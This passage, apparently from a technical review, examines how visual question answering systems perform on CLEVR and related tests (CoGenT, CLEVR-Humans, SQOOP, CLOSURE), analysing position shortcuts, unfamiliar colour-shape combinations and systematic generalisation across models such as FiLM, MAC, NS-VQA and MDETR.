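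| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow metal sphere | 1 | −1.5 |
| Purple metal cube | −2 | −2.5 |
| Purple rubber cube | 2 | −0.5 |
| Purple cubes in front of the sphere | metal | metal |
| Purple cubes in the front half | metal | metal and rubber |
| Does the half-picture rule give the answer? | yes | no |

A rough calculation shows how well this rule could do. Suppose a picture has a sphere with a red cube on one side and a blue cube on the other, all at random positions across the picture, and the system must name the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere. The right half of the picture contains the right-hand cube but not the other cube unless all three objects are in the same half, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the rule works 75% of the time. If the system picks one of the two cubes at random in the remaining cases, it gets 87.5% of the questions right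 without comparing either cube's position with the sphere's.

Among questions whose programs form a chain, the attention model was significantly less accurate on those with even one spatial relation than on those with none. Johnson and colleagues then removed every question that the half-picture rule could answer. On the remaining attribute queries, the attention model did significantly worse than before. On counting questions, no model beat the question-only LSTM, and on existence questions, none beat the method that always gave the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations meant and relied on absolute position instead.

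The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The half-picture rule tends to work when objects are far apart, so removing the questions it can answer leaves a larger share of scenes in which objects are close together. Those scenes would also be harder for a system that compared positions imprecisely. Existence questions could provide a sharper test. When they involve a single relation, the only ones left are those the half-picture rule gets wrong, so a system that always followed the rule would score 0%. A score no higher than the baseline of about 50% could result from following the rule or from guessing.

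### Relations that position cannot replace

The attention model did surprisingly well on some questions about relations. Johnson and colleagues report that it correctly answered 93% of attribute queries with one spatial relation, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" When the relation was a shared attribute, as in "the cube that is the same size as the sphere", it scored 78%. On questions with two spatial relations, it scored 92% when the relations formed a chain and 74% when they formed a tree, with two branches joined by "and".

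Johnson and colleagues attribute both gaps to a lack of short-term memory. To find a cube of the same size as the sphere, a system must store the sphere's size while it checks the cubes. For a tree-structured question, it must complete two searches and combine their results.

Shortcuts based on position are another possible explanation, which the paper does not discuss. Choosing the rightmost cube works for a chain but not for a tree, and it doesn't help find a cube of a particular size. The half-picture rule also works poorly for trees. If a question asks for a cube that is right of the sphere and left of the red thing, the cube would have to be in both halves of the picture at once. However, the attention model can't have fully learned the rightmost-cube rule, because removing the half-picture questions hurt its performance.

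The model's 93% did not reflect a general ability to use relations. On counting questions with one spatial relation, it scored 55%, while the LSTM, which did not see the picture, scored 50%.

### What these shortcuts could explain in later systems

Guessing from the question cannot account for near-perfect scores. Suppose a system answers a share *s* of the questions from the picture and guesses the rest with 47% accuracy, as the question-only LSTM does. Its total score is *s* + 0.47(1 − *s*). It would have to answer about 94% of the questions from the picture to score 97%, and about 98% to score 99%.

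The half-picture rule is also too inaccurate to explain the scores. A system using it with the 87.5% accuracy from the example above would miss one in eight of the attribute queries that depend on a relation, yet FiLM and MAC each answered more than 99% of all attribute queries correctly. Choosing the rightmost cube is harder to rule out for the relation-dependent queries, but it doesn't help with counting or existence questions, on which MAC scored 97.1% and 99.5%. Many of these questions involve spatial relations, so MAC must usually have taken the other object's position into account.

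Some of the weaknesses that Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 were also specific to the models they tested. They suggested that the attention model could not compare attributes because it could not attend to two objects at once. In their 2017 paper, they replaced the model's last linear layer with a small neural network and left the attention mechanism unchanged. Accuracy on comparing attributes rose from roughly 50–55% to 70–72%, and overall accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.2%, although the model became worse at naming attributes.

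No published study appears to have repeated the absolute-position analysis on a near-perfect model. Doing so would not be difficult, since the scene graphs and programs for CLEVR's validation set are public. A researcher could run the altered programs, remove the questions whose answers stay the same, and calculate the accuracy of a system such as FiLM or MAC on the rest. For NS-VQA the result is largely predictable, because its hand-written code always compares an object's coordinates with those of the object in the question.

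The nearest equivalent for a learned system is the version of FiLM that Perez and colleagues tested without position maps or mixing between cells. It still scored 95.3%, so FiLM evidently did not depend on the maps, its most direct source of absolute position. But its pretrained image features may also contain absolute position, and the experiment did not separate questions that the half-picture rule can answer from those it cannot.

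Johnson and colleagues observed that swapping the "left" and "right" modules in their module network drastically changed both its answer and the parts of the image it used. They took this as evidence that each module did its intended job, but a module that simply selected the left half of the image, rather than the area to the left of a given object, would have passed the same test.

Kuhnle and Copestake (2019), in *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, retrained several CLEVR systems on true or false statements about flat coloured shapes. FiLM and the Relation Network reached about 97% on statements such as "The leftmost circle is gray", which require finding an object at one edge of a group. On statements that relate two objects, such as "A square is above a circle", FiLM reached only 77% and the Relation Network 74%. Much of this gap comes from difficulty with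 statements that name two different shapes, which Kuhnle and Copestake found to be the systems' main weakness, rather than from a preference for the easier use of position. FiLM could learn to compare two positions, since it scored 95% on statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape".

MDETR's low score on one set of spatial CLEVR questions is weak evidence that it relied on a spatial shortcut. In *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision*, Zuo, Kayan and colleagues (2024) selected 500 CLEVR questions that contained words such as "left" and "behind". MDETR answered 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 99.7% on the full test. Zuo and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of the questions, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. If MDETR got 25.6% of spatial questions wrong, it could reach 99.7% overall only if such questions made up less than about 1.2% of the test, and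 they are far more common than that. People also scored lower on the 500 questions, at 61.6% compared with 92.6% in the original experiment. The selection of the questions or the way the researchers ran the test probably explains much of MDETR's drop.

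## Unfamiliar colour and shape combinations, and questions written by people

The standard CLEVR training set shows every shape in every colour, and its questions come from the same 90 families as the test questions. Two related datasets each remove one of these advantages. The Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT) gives cubes and cylinders colours they never had in training. CLEVR-Humans keeps the CLEVR pictures but uses questions written by people. Systems with near-perfect CLEVR scores drop 23 to 36 percentage points on CoGenT's new combinations and about 40 points on the human questions. Some extra training recovers much of the loss.

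### How CoGenT swaps the colours

Johnson and colleagues introduced CoGenT in their 2016 paper. It has two versions of the CLEVR world:

| Shape | Colours in condition A | Colours in condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight | all eight |

Researchers train systems on condition A and then test them separately on each condition. Condition B has new pairings of colour and shape, such as a red cube, but no new colours, shapes, relations or kinds of question. A system that had learned "red" and "cube" separately should therefore do equally well in both conditions.

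Spheres serve as a control because their colours are the same in A and B. If a system named sphere colours less accurately in B, the cause would have to be something other than the new pairings. Spheres also make the test fairer, since each colour appears on them as well as on one other shape during training.

In the 2016 experiments, every model named the colours of spheres about equally well in both conditions. On cubes and cylinders, the attention model's accuracy on colour questions fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. It could still name the same colours on spheres, so it had learned to recognise red, for example, but also that cubes are not red. A system that always chose from the four colours a shape had in training would get all these questions wrong in condition B, so the attention model did this only part of the time.

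Accuracy fell much less on questions about the material of cubes and cylinders. The attention model fell from 90% to 81%, and the other models did not fall. In condition A, metal and rubber both occur with every shape and every colour, so there is no false rule about material to learn. As Johnson and colleagues explain, a model that has seen metal cubes and red metal objects can recognise the material of a red metal cube. The attention model may have lost nine points because it sometimes failed to find the red cube, which it has to do before it can name the material.

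### Results for the near-perfect systems

Later systems did much better in condition A but had the same problem in condition B. The table gives the scores from each system's paper before and after fine-tuning, which means training a finished system further on a small amount of new data. Here, all the new data came from condition B.

| System | A | B | A after fine-tuning | B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
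| Johnson and colleagues' module network (18,000 programs) | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 75.6% | 80.8% | 96.9% |
| Transparency by Design (with attention penalty) | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| MDETR | 99.8% | 76.7% | – | – |

A high score in condition A does not reliably predict a high score in condition B. NS-VQA and MDETR tie in A but are almost 13 points apart in B. Even the question-only LSTM fell from 55.2% to 50.9% in Johnson and colleagues' 2017 experiments. For example, the answer to "What shape is the red thing?" is never "cube" in A, so some of the accuracy there comes from guesses that stop working in B.

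Fine-tuning takes little data. The first three systems in the table used 3,000 images and 30,000 questions, and Johnson and colleagues found that about a third of that was enough for their network to learn the new combinations. NS-VQA used 1,000 labelled images and no questions.

Three of the four fine-tuned systems then lost more than 17 points in A. NS-VQA's accuracy in A dropped to 64.9%, almost exactly its earlier score in B, so it had apparently replaced one set of false colour and shape pairings with the opposite set. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on images from both conditions, it scored 99.6% in A and 99.0% in B. Transparency by Design lost only two points in A, even without such a mixture. In *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*, Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) gained 15 points by fine-tuning a simplified version of MAC, but found that improper fine-tuning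 could lower its accuracy.

### Recognising the objects or reasoning about them

A system could fail in condition B because it misidentifies objects or because it reasons badly about objects it has identified correctly. Mascharka and colleagues looked at how well Transparency by Design recognised single attributes. Its probability of identifying a shape was 0.90 for combinations seen in training and 0.22 for new ones. For colours, the probability fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. In one picture, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder, while the module for brown found both the brown sphere and the brown cylinder.

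Accuracy probably falls more for shape than for colour because colour is a better clue to shape than shape is to colour. In condition A, knowing that an object is a cube leaves four possible colours, but knowing that it is cyan rules out a cube. A system could learn to recognise spheres by their outline and sort everything else by colour, calling gray, blue, brown and yellow objects cubes and the rest cylinders. It would make no mistakes in A, but in B it would get every sphere right and every cube and cylinder wrong, scoring about 33% on shape questions if the three shapes are equally common.

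MDETR's accuracy on shape questions fell from 99.98% in condition A to 34.68% in condition B, which led Kamath and colleagues to suspect that the model had learned a strong false link between shape and colour. Random guessing would also score about 33%, so this result alone does not prove that MDETR used colour to infer shape.

NS-VQA provides a more direct test, because it uses separate parts to recognise objects and answer questions. Yi and colleagues found that its recogniser was classifying shapes by colour. They trained a separate network to recognise shapes from grayscale images, using no data from condition B, and the system then scored 99.6% in A and 98.4% in B.

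Results in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018) point to the same cause. The paper describes a module network that works on a scene graph instead of directly on the picture. With objects detected from the picture, the network scored 98.1% in A and 72.6% in B. With the true scene graphs and the correct programs, it scored 100% in both.

These two systems therefore fail at perception, which limits what CoGenT can show about spatial reasoning. A system that mistakes a cyan cube for a cylinder may correctly find everything to the right of the wrong object. NS-VQA's score falls by 36 points even though it applies the same hand-written rule for "right of" in both conditions. End-to-end models such as FiLM have no separate recogniser to replace, so it is harder to tell how much of their loss comes from perception.

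### Whether the mistake is reasonable

One objection to CoGenT is that it penalises systems for learning patterns that hold in their training data. Johnson and colleagues write that a model that never sees red cubes "has no incentive" to learn that "red" refers to colour and not shape. Perez and colleagues note that FiLM's bias against cyan cubes helps reduce its training error.

The example of "red" leaves out the spheres in condition A, some of which are red. Because red appears on both spheres and cylinders, and cylinders also come in other colours, a system has good reason to treat red as a colour. The objection is stronger for the word "cube", because nothing in condition A distinguishes its normal meaning from "not a sphere, and gray, blue, brown or yellow".

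This may excuse the system's errors, but it also weakens the evidence from its score. If two meanings fit the training data equally well, 99.8% accuracy in A cannot show whether the system learned the normal one, which it needs to recognise a cyan cube.

The objection does rule out reading CoGenT as evidence that systems trained on standard CLEVR confuse shapes. Those systems have seen cyan cubes, and there is no reason to think they mistake them for cylinders. NS-VQA scored 99.7% in condition B when its recogniser was trained on ordinary CLEVR images. CoGenT shows how the same designs behave when the training data leave out some combinations of colour and shape, which standard CLEVR never tests.

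*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called CLEVR-HOPE to compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations of attributes. More training data did not reduce the gap between the two, but more diverse data did. The experiments suggest that the gap narrows as a model sees more distinct combinations of attribute types during training.

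### Methods that narrow the gap

FiLM had learned colour and shape more separately than its score suggested. It converts each question into a list of settings for its image network. Perez and colleagues constructed settings for "How many cyan cubes are there?" by adding those for "How many cyan spheres are there?" and "How many brown cubes are there?", then subtracting those for "How many brown spheres are there?" The last three questions describe combinations that occur in condition A.

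This method applied to about a third of the questions in condition B and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%, with no further training. FiLM's overall accuracy in B rose from 75.6% to 78.8%. Later papers often list 78.8% as FiLM's ordinary score.

*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes DEAL, a system trained to separate concepts using only images, questions and answers. During training, DEAL changes all but one of the concepts in its internal description of an input, processes the description again, and learns to keep the remaining concept the same. If changing "red" also altered "cube", for instance, training would correct this. DEAL also trains on altered combinations, learning to change its answer to match. It outperformed the best previous method on CoGenT by 1.5%.

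The grayscale version of NS-VQA had already nearly eliminated the gap, but only because its designers knew that colour was misleading and could remove it. DEAL does not require that knowledge, so it could be useful when nobody knows in advance which attribute causes the problem.

### Questions that people wrote

For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write questions about CLEVR pictures that would be "hard for a smart robot to answer". The workers saw some CLEVR questions first and could only ask questions with answers that CLEVR uses. The researchers then asked three other workers to answer each question and discarded it if most of them got it wrong. The final dataset has 17,817 training questions, 7,202 validation questions and 7,145 test questions, with one question per image.

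Some of the questions just reword CLEVR questions, for example by calling a cube a "box". Others need operations that CLEVR lacks. Perez and colleagues give examples about partly hidden objects, a shape reflected in a large cube, and which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed. At least one question, "What object is the color of grass?", requires common-sense knowledge, although Johnson and colleagues write that the questions do not.

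People also use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR. A system can therefore apply CLEVR's geometric rule perfectly and still get a CLEVR-Humans question wrong, so a wrong answer there is not always a failure of spatial reasoning.

The table compares accuracy on standard CLEVR with accuracy on CLEVR-Humans, before and after fine-tuning on the human training questions. The MAC and MDETR results on human questions come from Kamath and colleagues.

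| System | CLEVR | Human questions | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only LSTM | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Improved attention model | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Module network (18,000 programs) | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 59.9% | 81.7% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | – | 67.8% |

Most of the progress on CLEVR does not carry over to questions written by people until models are fine-tuned on such questions. Before fine-tuning, MDETR beats the improved attention model by 26.5 points on CLEVR but by only 9.5 points on human questions. After fine-tuning, its lead on human questions grows to 24.1 points. MDETR seems to have had abilities that were useful for these questions but could not apply them until it was trained on the way people phrase them.

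### Unknown words and missing operations

Most of these systems cannot at first interpret a word that does not occur in CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues gave each new word a random representation, then fine-tuned the program generator but not the modules, so their 12.6-point gain came entirely from handling the questions differently. The generator learned, for example, to use the existing cube module for "box". Perez and colleagues also left FiLM's image network unchanged and gained 19.3 points.

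Fine-tuning improves a system's understanding of words, but it also teaches the system which answers are likely. The question-only LSTM gained nine points without seeing any pictures. FiLM's fine-tuned language part also learned to make the existing image network perform new operations. It correctly answered a question about "the matte object farthest to the right", a phrase that does not appear in CLEVR. For the question about removing all the cubes, it answered "rubber" when the answer should have been a shape.

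The two systems with fixed lists of functions seem to reach a limit. Trained on 18,000 CLEVR programs and then fine-tuned, the module network scored 66.6% and NS-VQA 67.0%, although the module network learned its operations and NS-VQA used hand-written code. NS-VQA did no better with 18,000 programs than with 500. Both systems lack functions for questions such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?", and learning more vocabulary cannot add them. FiLM, MAC and MDETR, which have no fixed list, scored 8 to 14 points higher than NS-VQA's best result.

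Vision-language models (VLMs), large general-purpose models that take images and text and produce text, have already learned the everyday words. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested two small VLMs on CLEVR-Humans without training them on it. InternVL2.5 answered 86.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2-VL 84.1%. The paper's own method, also called NePTune, uses a language model to write a Python program and a VLM to evaluate the individual objects. It scored 87.7%.

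InternVL2.5 scored 90.3% on standard CLEVR, so it lost about four points on the questions written by people. LEFT and NeSyCoCo, two systems trained on CLEVR, fell from about 99.5% to about 56%. Both tests use the same kind of pictures, so their much larger drop must come from the wording of the questions, the operations the questions require, or both.

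## Familiar phrases in unfamiliar questions

Standard CLEVR uses the same question forms for training and testing, so its scores don't show whether a system can handle familiar phrases in new combinations. Two other datasets test this. SQOOP's test questions pair objects that never appear together in a training question. CLOSURE puts CLEVR's phrases into question forms that CLEVR lacks. One model, MDETR, answers 99.7% of CLEVR questions correctly but only 53.3% of CLOSURE questions.

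### New pairs of objects

SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), from *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), is much simpler than CLEVR. Its small pictures show five characters, each a letter or digit, at random positions, with yes/no questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

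The training questions pair each first character with only a few second characters. In the hardest version, each has a single partner, so a system trains on 36 × 4 = 144 questions and is tested on the other 4,896. For example, it might train on questions about A and B and about C and D, then be tested on one about A and D. Every version has a million training examples, so each question in the hardest version appears with thousands of different pictures.

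When the answer is "no", both characters are still in the picture, along with others that make guessing harder. For "Is there an A left of a D?", the A is left of some other character, and some other character is left of the D. A system therefore has to find both characters and compare their positions.

Several module networks in the study have exactly three modules. In the tree layout, one module finds the A, another finds the D, and the third takes both results and checks the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its result to the next.

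The tree network answered questions about new pairs almost perfectly, even in the hardest version. In that version, FiLM averaged 65% and MAC 86%, although both scored above 99% when their training questions covered every pair. The Relation Network failed to learn the task in any version. The chain network also learned easily from the full set of pairs, but on new pairs in the hardest version it scored barely above chance, and five separately trained copies of it agreed hardly more often than chance. A modular network therefore also needed connections between its modules that suited the question.

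MAC's runs differed widely, which its average score doesn't show. In 3 of 15 runs it scored about 99.5% on the hardest version, while FiLM got about 30% wrong in every run. In MAC's successful runs, one of its steps focused on the name of the first character and another on the name of the second. So MAC can represent a systematic solution, but training usually doesn't find one.

The tree network's designers chose its layout. Bahdanau and colleagues also let a network choose between tree and chain during training, and in the hardest version the result depended heavily on the initial probability of using the tree. When it was 90%, accuracy was above 99%. When it was 10%, accuracy was 68% with one type of module and 52% with another, and training did not shift either network towards the tree. The researchers consider even 10% a very lucky start, since a more complex dataset would have far more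 layouts to choose from.

In a further experiment, the tree layout was fixed but each module learned which words to use. Accuracy averaged 73% when each character had one partner in the training questions. With two partners, nine of the module network's ten runs were almost perfect, while MAC succeeded in only one of ten. The module network needed only a little more variety in the training questions to find the systematic solution.

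Variety in the training pictures also matters. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) removed the other three characters from the training pictures, so that each character appeared with only one other. The accuracy of the better of their two tree networks on new pairs fell from almost 100% to 88.5%.

### The seven CLOSURE tests

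Bahdanau also led the work on *CLOSURE*, which applies the same idea to CLEVR itself. It focuses on same-attribute relations, which CLEVR leaves out of several contexts where it uses spatial relations. A CLEVR question may ask about "the cube that is the same size as the sphere", but the sphere's description never contains another relation. CLEVR also never uses a same-attribute relation in a comparison between two objects, or in a phrase with "and" or "or".

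The researchers made seven new question forms by taking CLEVR forms with spatial relations and replacing one relation with a same-attribute relation. In the new forms' names, "mat" stands for "matching", the researchers' word for same-attribute relations, and "spa" stands for "spatial".

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| `embed_spa_mat` | Is there a cube that is the same size as the sphere left of the red thing? |
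| `embed_mat_spa` | Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same size as the cylinder? |
| `compare_mat` | There is another thing that is the same size as the cube; does it have the same color as the cylinder? |
| `compare_mat_spa` | There is another thing that is the same size as the cube; does it have the same color as the sphere behind the cylinder? |
| `and_mat_spa` | What is the material of the thing that is behind the cube and is the same size as the sphere? |
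| `or_mat` | How many things are cubes or spheres that are the same color as the cylinder? |
| `or_mat_spa` | How many things are cubes behind the sphere or cylinders that are the same size as the red thing? |

These questions have zero probability in CLEVR because its generator can only fill in templates, and none of them has these forms.

Each test has 3,600 questions about ordinary CLEVR pictures. The objects are of the same kinds as in training, unlike in CoGenT, so an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape cannot cause the errors. For comparison, the researchers measured each system's accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions, which have a spatial relation instead of the same-attribute relation.

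The example scene from earlier sections shows how small the change is. It has a small red metal cube, a large gray metal cylinder, a small blue rubber sphere and a large green rubber sphere. The `compare_mat` question in the table has this program:

`equal_color(query_color(unique(same_size(unique(filter_shape(cube, scene()))))), query_color(unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))`

| Step | Function | Result |
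|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene`, `filter_shape`: cube, `unique` | the red cube |
| 2 | `same_size` | a set containing only the blue sphere |
| 3 | `unique`, `query_color` | blue |
| 4 | `scene`, `filter_shape`: cylinder, `unique` | the gray cylinder |
| 5 | `query_color` | gray |
| 6 | `equal_color` | no |

The matching CLEVR question is "There is a thing in front of the cube; does it have the same color as the cylinder?" Its program is identical except that step 2 is `relate` (in front), which finds the green sphere. CLEVR contains many programs with `same_size` and many with `equal_color`, but none with both.

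Failure on CLOSURE is mainly evidence about how a system combines phrases. A system could do badly on all seven tests and still identify exactly which objects are left of the sphere. SQOOP tests spatial relations more directly, because the system has to apply the relation to new objects.

### Scores without further training

The table shows average accuracy over five or ten training runs. "Tensor modules" come from Johnson and colleagues' module network, and "vector modules" from Vector-NMN, a new design in *CLOSURE*. In two columns, the module networks receive the correct program for each test question, and in the other two a program generator has to write it. The generators trained on programs for all of the roughly 700,000 CLEVR training questions.

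| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules | Tensor, correct programs | Vector modules | Vector, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `and_mat_spa` | 41.4% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 37.6% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% |
| `or_mat` | 34.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 34.1% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 91.5% |
| `or_mat_spa` | 35.2% | 70.4% | 50.4% | 25.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 88.6% |
| `embed_spa_mat` | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
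| `embed_mat_spa` | 62.0% | 76.8% | 97.3% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| `compare_mat` | 66.2% | 65.3% | 96.1% | 89.2% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| `compare_mat_spa` | 65.8% | 66.2% | 95.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |

Some of these scores are close to what guessing would achieve. The `embed` and `compare` questions have yes/no answers, so FiLM and MAC's 65–66% on comparisons is only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The answers to the two "or" tests are always 1, 2 or 3, in equal proportions, so guessing among those three would score about 33%. FiLM scored 34.4% and 35.2% on these tests.

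Every system scored much higher on the closest CLEVR questions. On the ones corresponding to `or_mat`, FiLM scored 91% and MAC 95.3%. FiLM's gap is smaller on `or_mat_spa` because it scored only 75% on the corresponding CLEVR questions.

### Why a perfect executor did not help

NS-VQA runs its programs with hand-written code, which can run new combinations of functions correctly. In this experiment the program generator was the system's only learned part, and the system scored 100% on standard CLEVR. Its errors on CLOSURE must therefore come from the generator writing the wrong program.

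The question in the `and_mat_spa` example is about a thing "behind the cube" and "the same size as the sphere". In CLEVR, "and" only joins two spatial relations, as in "behind the cube and left of the sphere". If the generator follows that pattern and writes `relate` (left) instead of `same_size`, the code will search to the left of the sphere and answer a different question. NS-VQA's 33.3% on this test is no better than guessing, which would score about 36% if the questions cover the four attributes equally often.

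Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, built a better generator, which works out a small program for each stretch of the question and then joins neighbouring pieces. The piece for "the same size as the sphere" can stay the same whether it follows "and" or stands alone. On CLOSURE, this method was 34.6 percentage points more accurate than comparable generators that write a program one symbol at a time, though it benefited from a short hand-made list of phrases for the functions. *On graph-based reentrancy-free semantic parsing* (2023) also found that symbol-by-symbol generators lose a lot of accuracy on new combinations.

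### Why correct programs were not always enough

Giving tensor modules the correct programs removes the language problem, yet raises their score on `or_mat` only to 44.8%. Every module is correctly placed and extensively trained, but it now receives input from a combination of modules that was absent from its training.

The researchers suspected that the modules pass on too much information. Each tensor module outputs a grid of 25,088 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for details that help the modules that usually come next but interfere with others. A module that works well in familiar programs may therefore not have learned a self-contained operation such as "find everything of the same size".

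A Vector-NMN module passes on a much shorter list of numbers. It processes the image again each time, using settings like FiLM's that depend on its function and on the outputs of earlier modules. It then keeps only the highest value of each feature across the image. With correct programs, the vector modules scored 91.5% on `or_mat`, close to their 92.7% on the corresponding CLEVR questions. Their one clear failure was `and_mat_spa`, where they scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on the corresponding CLEVR questions.

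Two intermediate designs help explain the improvement. One gave tensor modules direct access to the image. The other also shared weights between modules but still output the full grid. Neither generalised as well as Vector-NMN, so reducing the output to a short list appears to matter most.

Short lists are not the better choice for every task. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, found that vector modules did very poorly on new question forms in the SHAPES dataset. They suspect that the task requires modules to pass on detailed positions, which a vector module tends to lose. Tensor modules had also generalised perfectly on SQOOP in the tree layout, and *CLOSURE* does not settle why the results differ.

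### Variation between runs and the test that every system passed

Systems with nearly the same CLEVR score can score very differently on CLOSURE, even when they share a design and training data and differ mainly in their random starting values. Across runs of MAC, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.11 percentage points on standard CLEVR but 25 points on the CLOSURE test `and_mat_spa`. For NS-VQA, it was 28 points on `or_mat`. NS-VQA's average of 69.5% on `or_mat` therefore combines good and bad runs, and a single run would be weak evidence about the design.

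The researchers also ran Hudson and Manning's original code for MAC, because their main results came from a reimplementation. The original scored 77.1% on `and_mat_spa` but only 57.8% on `or_mat`, roughly the reverse of the reimplementation's scores. Both versions had serious problems with the new forms, but ranking them by any one test would be unwise.

Every system scored between 93.4% and 99.0% on `embed_spa_mat`, so unfamiliar wording alone is not enough to make them fail. FiLM, MAC and the tensor modules did much worse on the similar `embed_mat_spa` test, which reverses the order of the two relations.

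Part of that difference could come from an ambiguity that Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*. In "Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same size as the cylinder?", "that is the same size" could describe the cube or the sphere. In CLOSURE, only the answer for the sphere counts as correct. Bogin and colleagues scored each system under both readings and kept the better result. FiLM then averaged 60.1% across the seven tests, compared with 56.9% in the original results, and MAC averaged 72.4%, compared with 73.8%, so the ambiguity explains little of the overall drop. It also can't explain why tensor modules scored only 79.3% with correct programs, which have just one reading.

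### Thirty-six examples of each form

The researchers then gave three of the systems 36 training examples of each new form, 252 in total. They repeated these examples 300 times and mixed them with the normal CLEVR training set. NS-VQA and Vector-NMN learned either from the correct programs for the new questions or, using REINFORCE, from the answers alone. MAC does not use programs, so it learned only from the answers.

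| Test | MAC | NS-VQA, answers only | NS-VQA, with programs | Vector modules, answers only | Vector modules, with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `and_mat_spa` | 93.0% | 51.2% | 100% | 40.8% | 87.8% |
| `or_mat` | 91.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| `or_mat_spa` | 88.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| `embed_spa_mat` | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| `embed_mat_spa` | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
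| `compare_mat` | 80.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| `compare_mat_spa` | 83.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

The program-based systems either adapted almost completely or hardly at all. On `and_mat_spa`, their generators gave the correct programs such a low probability that REINFORCE never sampled them and so could not reinforce them. MAC improved on every test that it had not already passed, including `and_mat_spa`, but usually stayed 5 to 20 points below its accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions.

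One can read these results as a sign that the systems almost had the ability before they saw the new examples. Thirty-six examples are far too few to teach a system from scratch what "the same size as" means or how to compare two colours, and NS-VQA's code did not change. The examples must have connected skills the systems already had, much as fine-tuning on human questions taught Johnson and colleagues' generator to send "box" to the existing module for cubes.

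The opposite reading is that the systems had to be taught the ability. People do not need 36 examples to understand a sentence that joins "behind the cube" and "the same size as the sphere", and a fully systematic system would not either. The new examples also came from the same templates as the test questions, so after this training CLOSURE no longer tested these systems on unfamiliar forms.

Both readings are partly true, because the systems had most of the operations but lacked a general rule for combining them. It is less clear whether the examples taught them such a rule. Training on six of the forms and testing on the seventh would help settle this, but the systems were trained on all seven at once.

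### How modular a network should be

Networks whose parts work independently do better on CLOSURE, which might suggest dividing them as finely as possible. D'Amario and colleagues tested this on Vector-NMN's image encoder, the part that first processes the picture. Normally all modules share one encoder. The researchers gave each of eight groups of functions its own, such as one for colours, one for shapes and one for spatial relations. All versions had correct programs.

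On CoGenT, accuracy on the new colour and shape combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. On CLOSURE, the separate encoders lowered all seven scores. For example, the score on `or_mat` fell from 91.5% to 70.3%, and the score on `and_mat_spa` fell from 86.3% to 65.8%.

D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more separate parts allow more distinct networks, so the network for an unfamiliar program may differ more from those used in training. They call for further analysis because this was only a pilot experiment. The same change helped with new kinds of object but hurt with new kinds of question, so a gain on one test of systematic generalisation does not guarantee a gain on another.

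Consistent use of modules seems to matter more than their number. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) built modules from transformer layers and again supplied correct programs. With one module for each of CLEVR's functions, the network scored 90.9% on CLOSURE. With 12 modules, each shared by a group of functions, it scored 93.7% when the groups contained similar functions and 93.0% when they were random. But when the researchers assigned the 12 modules by position in the program, so that the same function could use different modules, the score fell to 68.4%. Accuracy on standard CLEVR fell much less, from about 98% to 92.2%.

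An ordinary transformer scored 57.4% on CLOSURE when given the questions and only 64.5% when given the correct programs instead. Having the correct steps was not enough for a network with no fixed part to carry out each one. The best version of the module network, which runs the branches of a program separately and then joins them, scored 95.4%.

### Learning to combine phrases from less supervision

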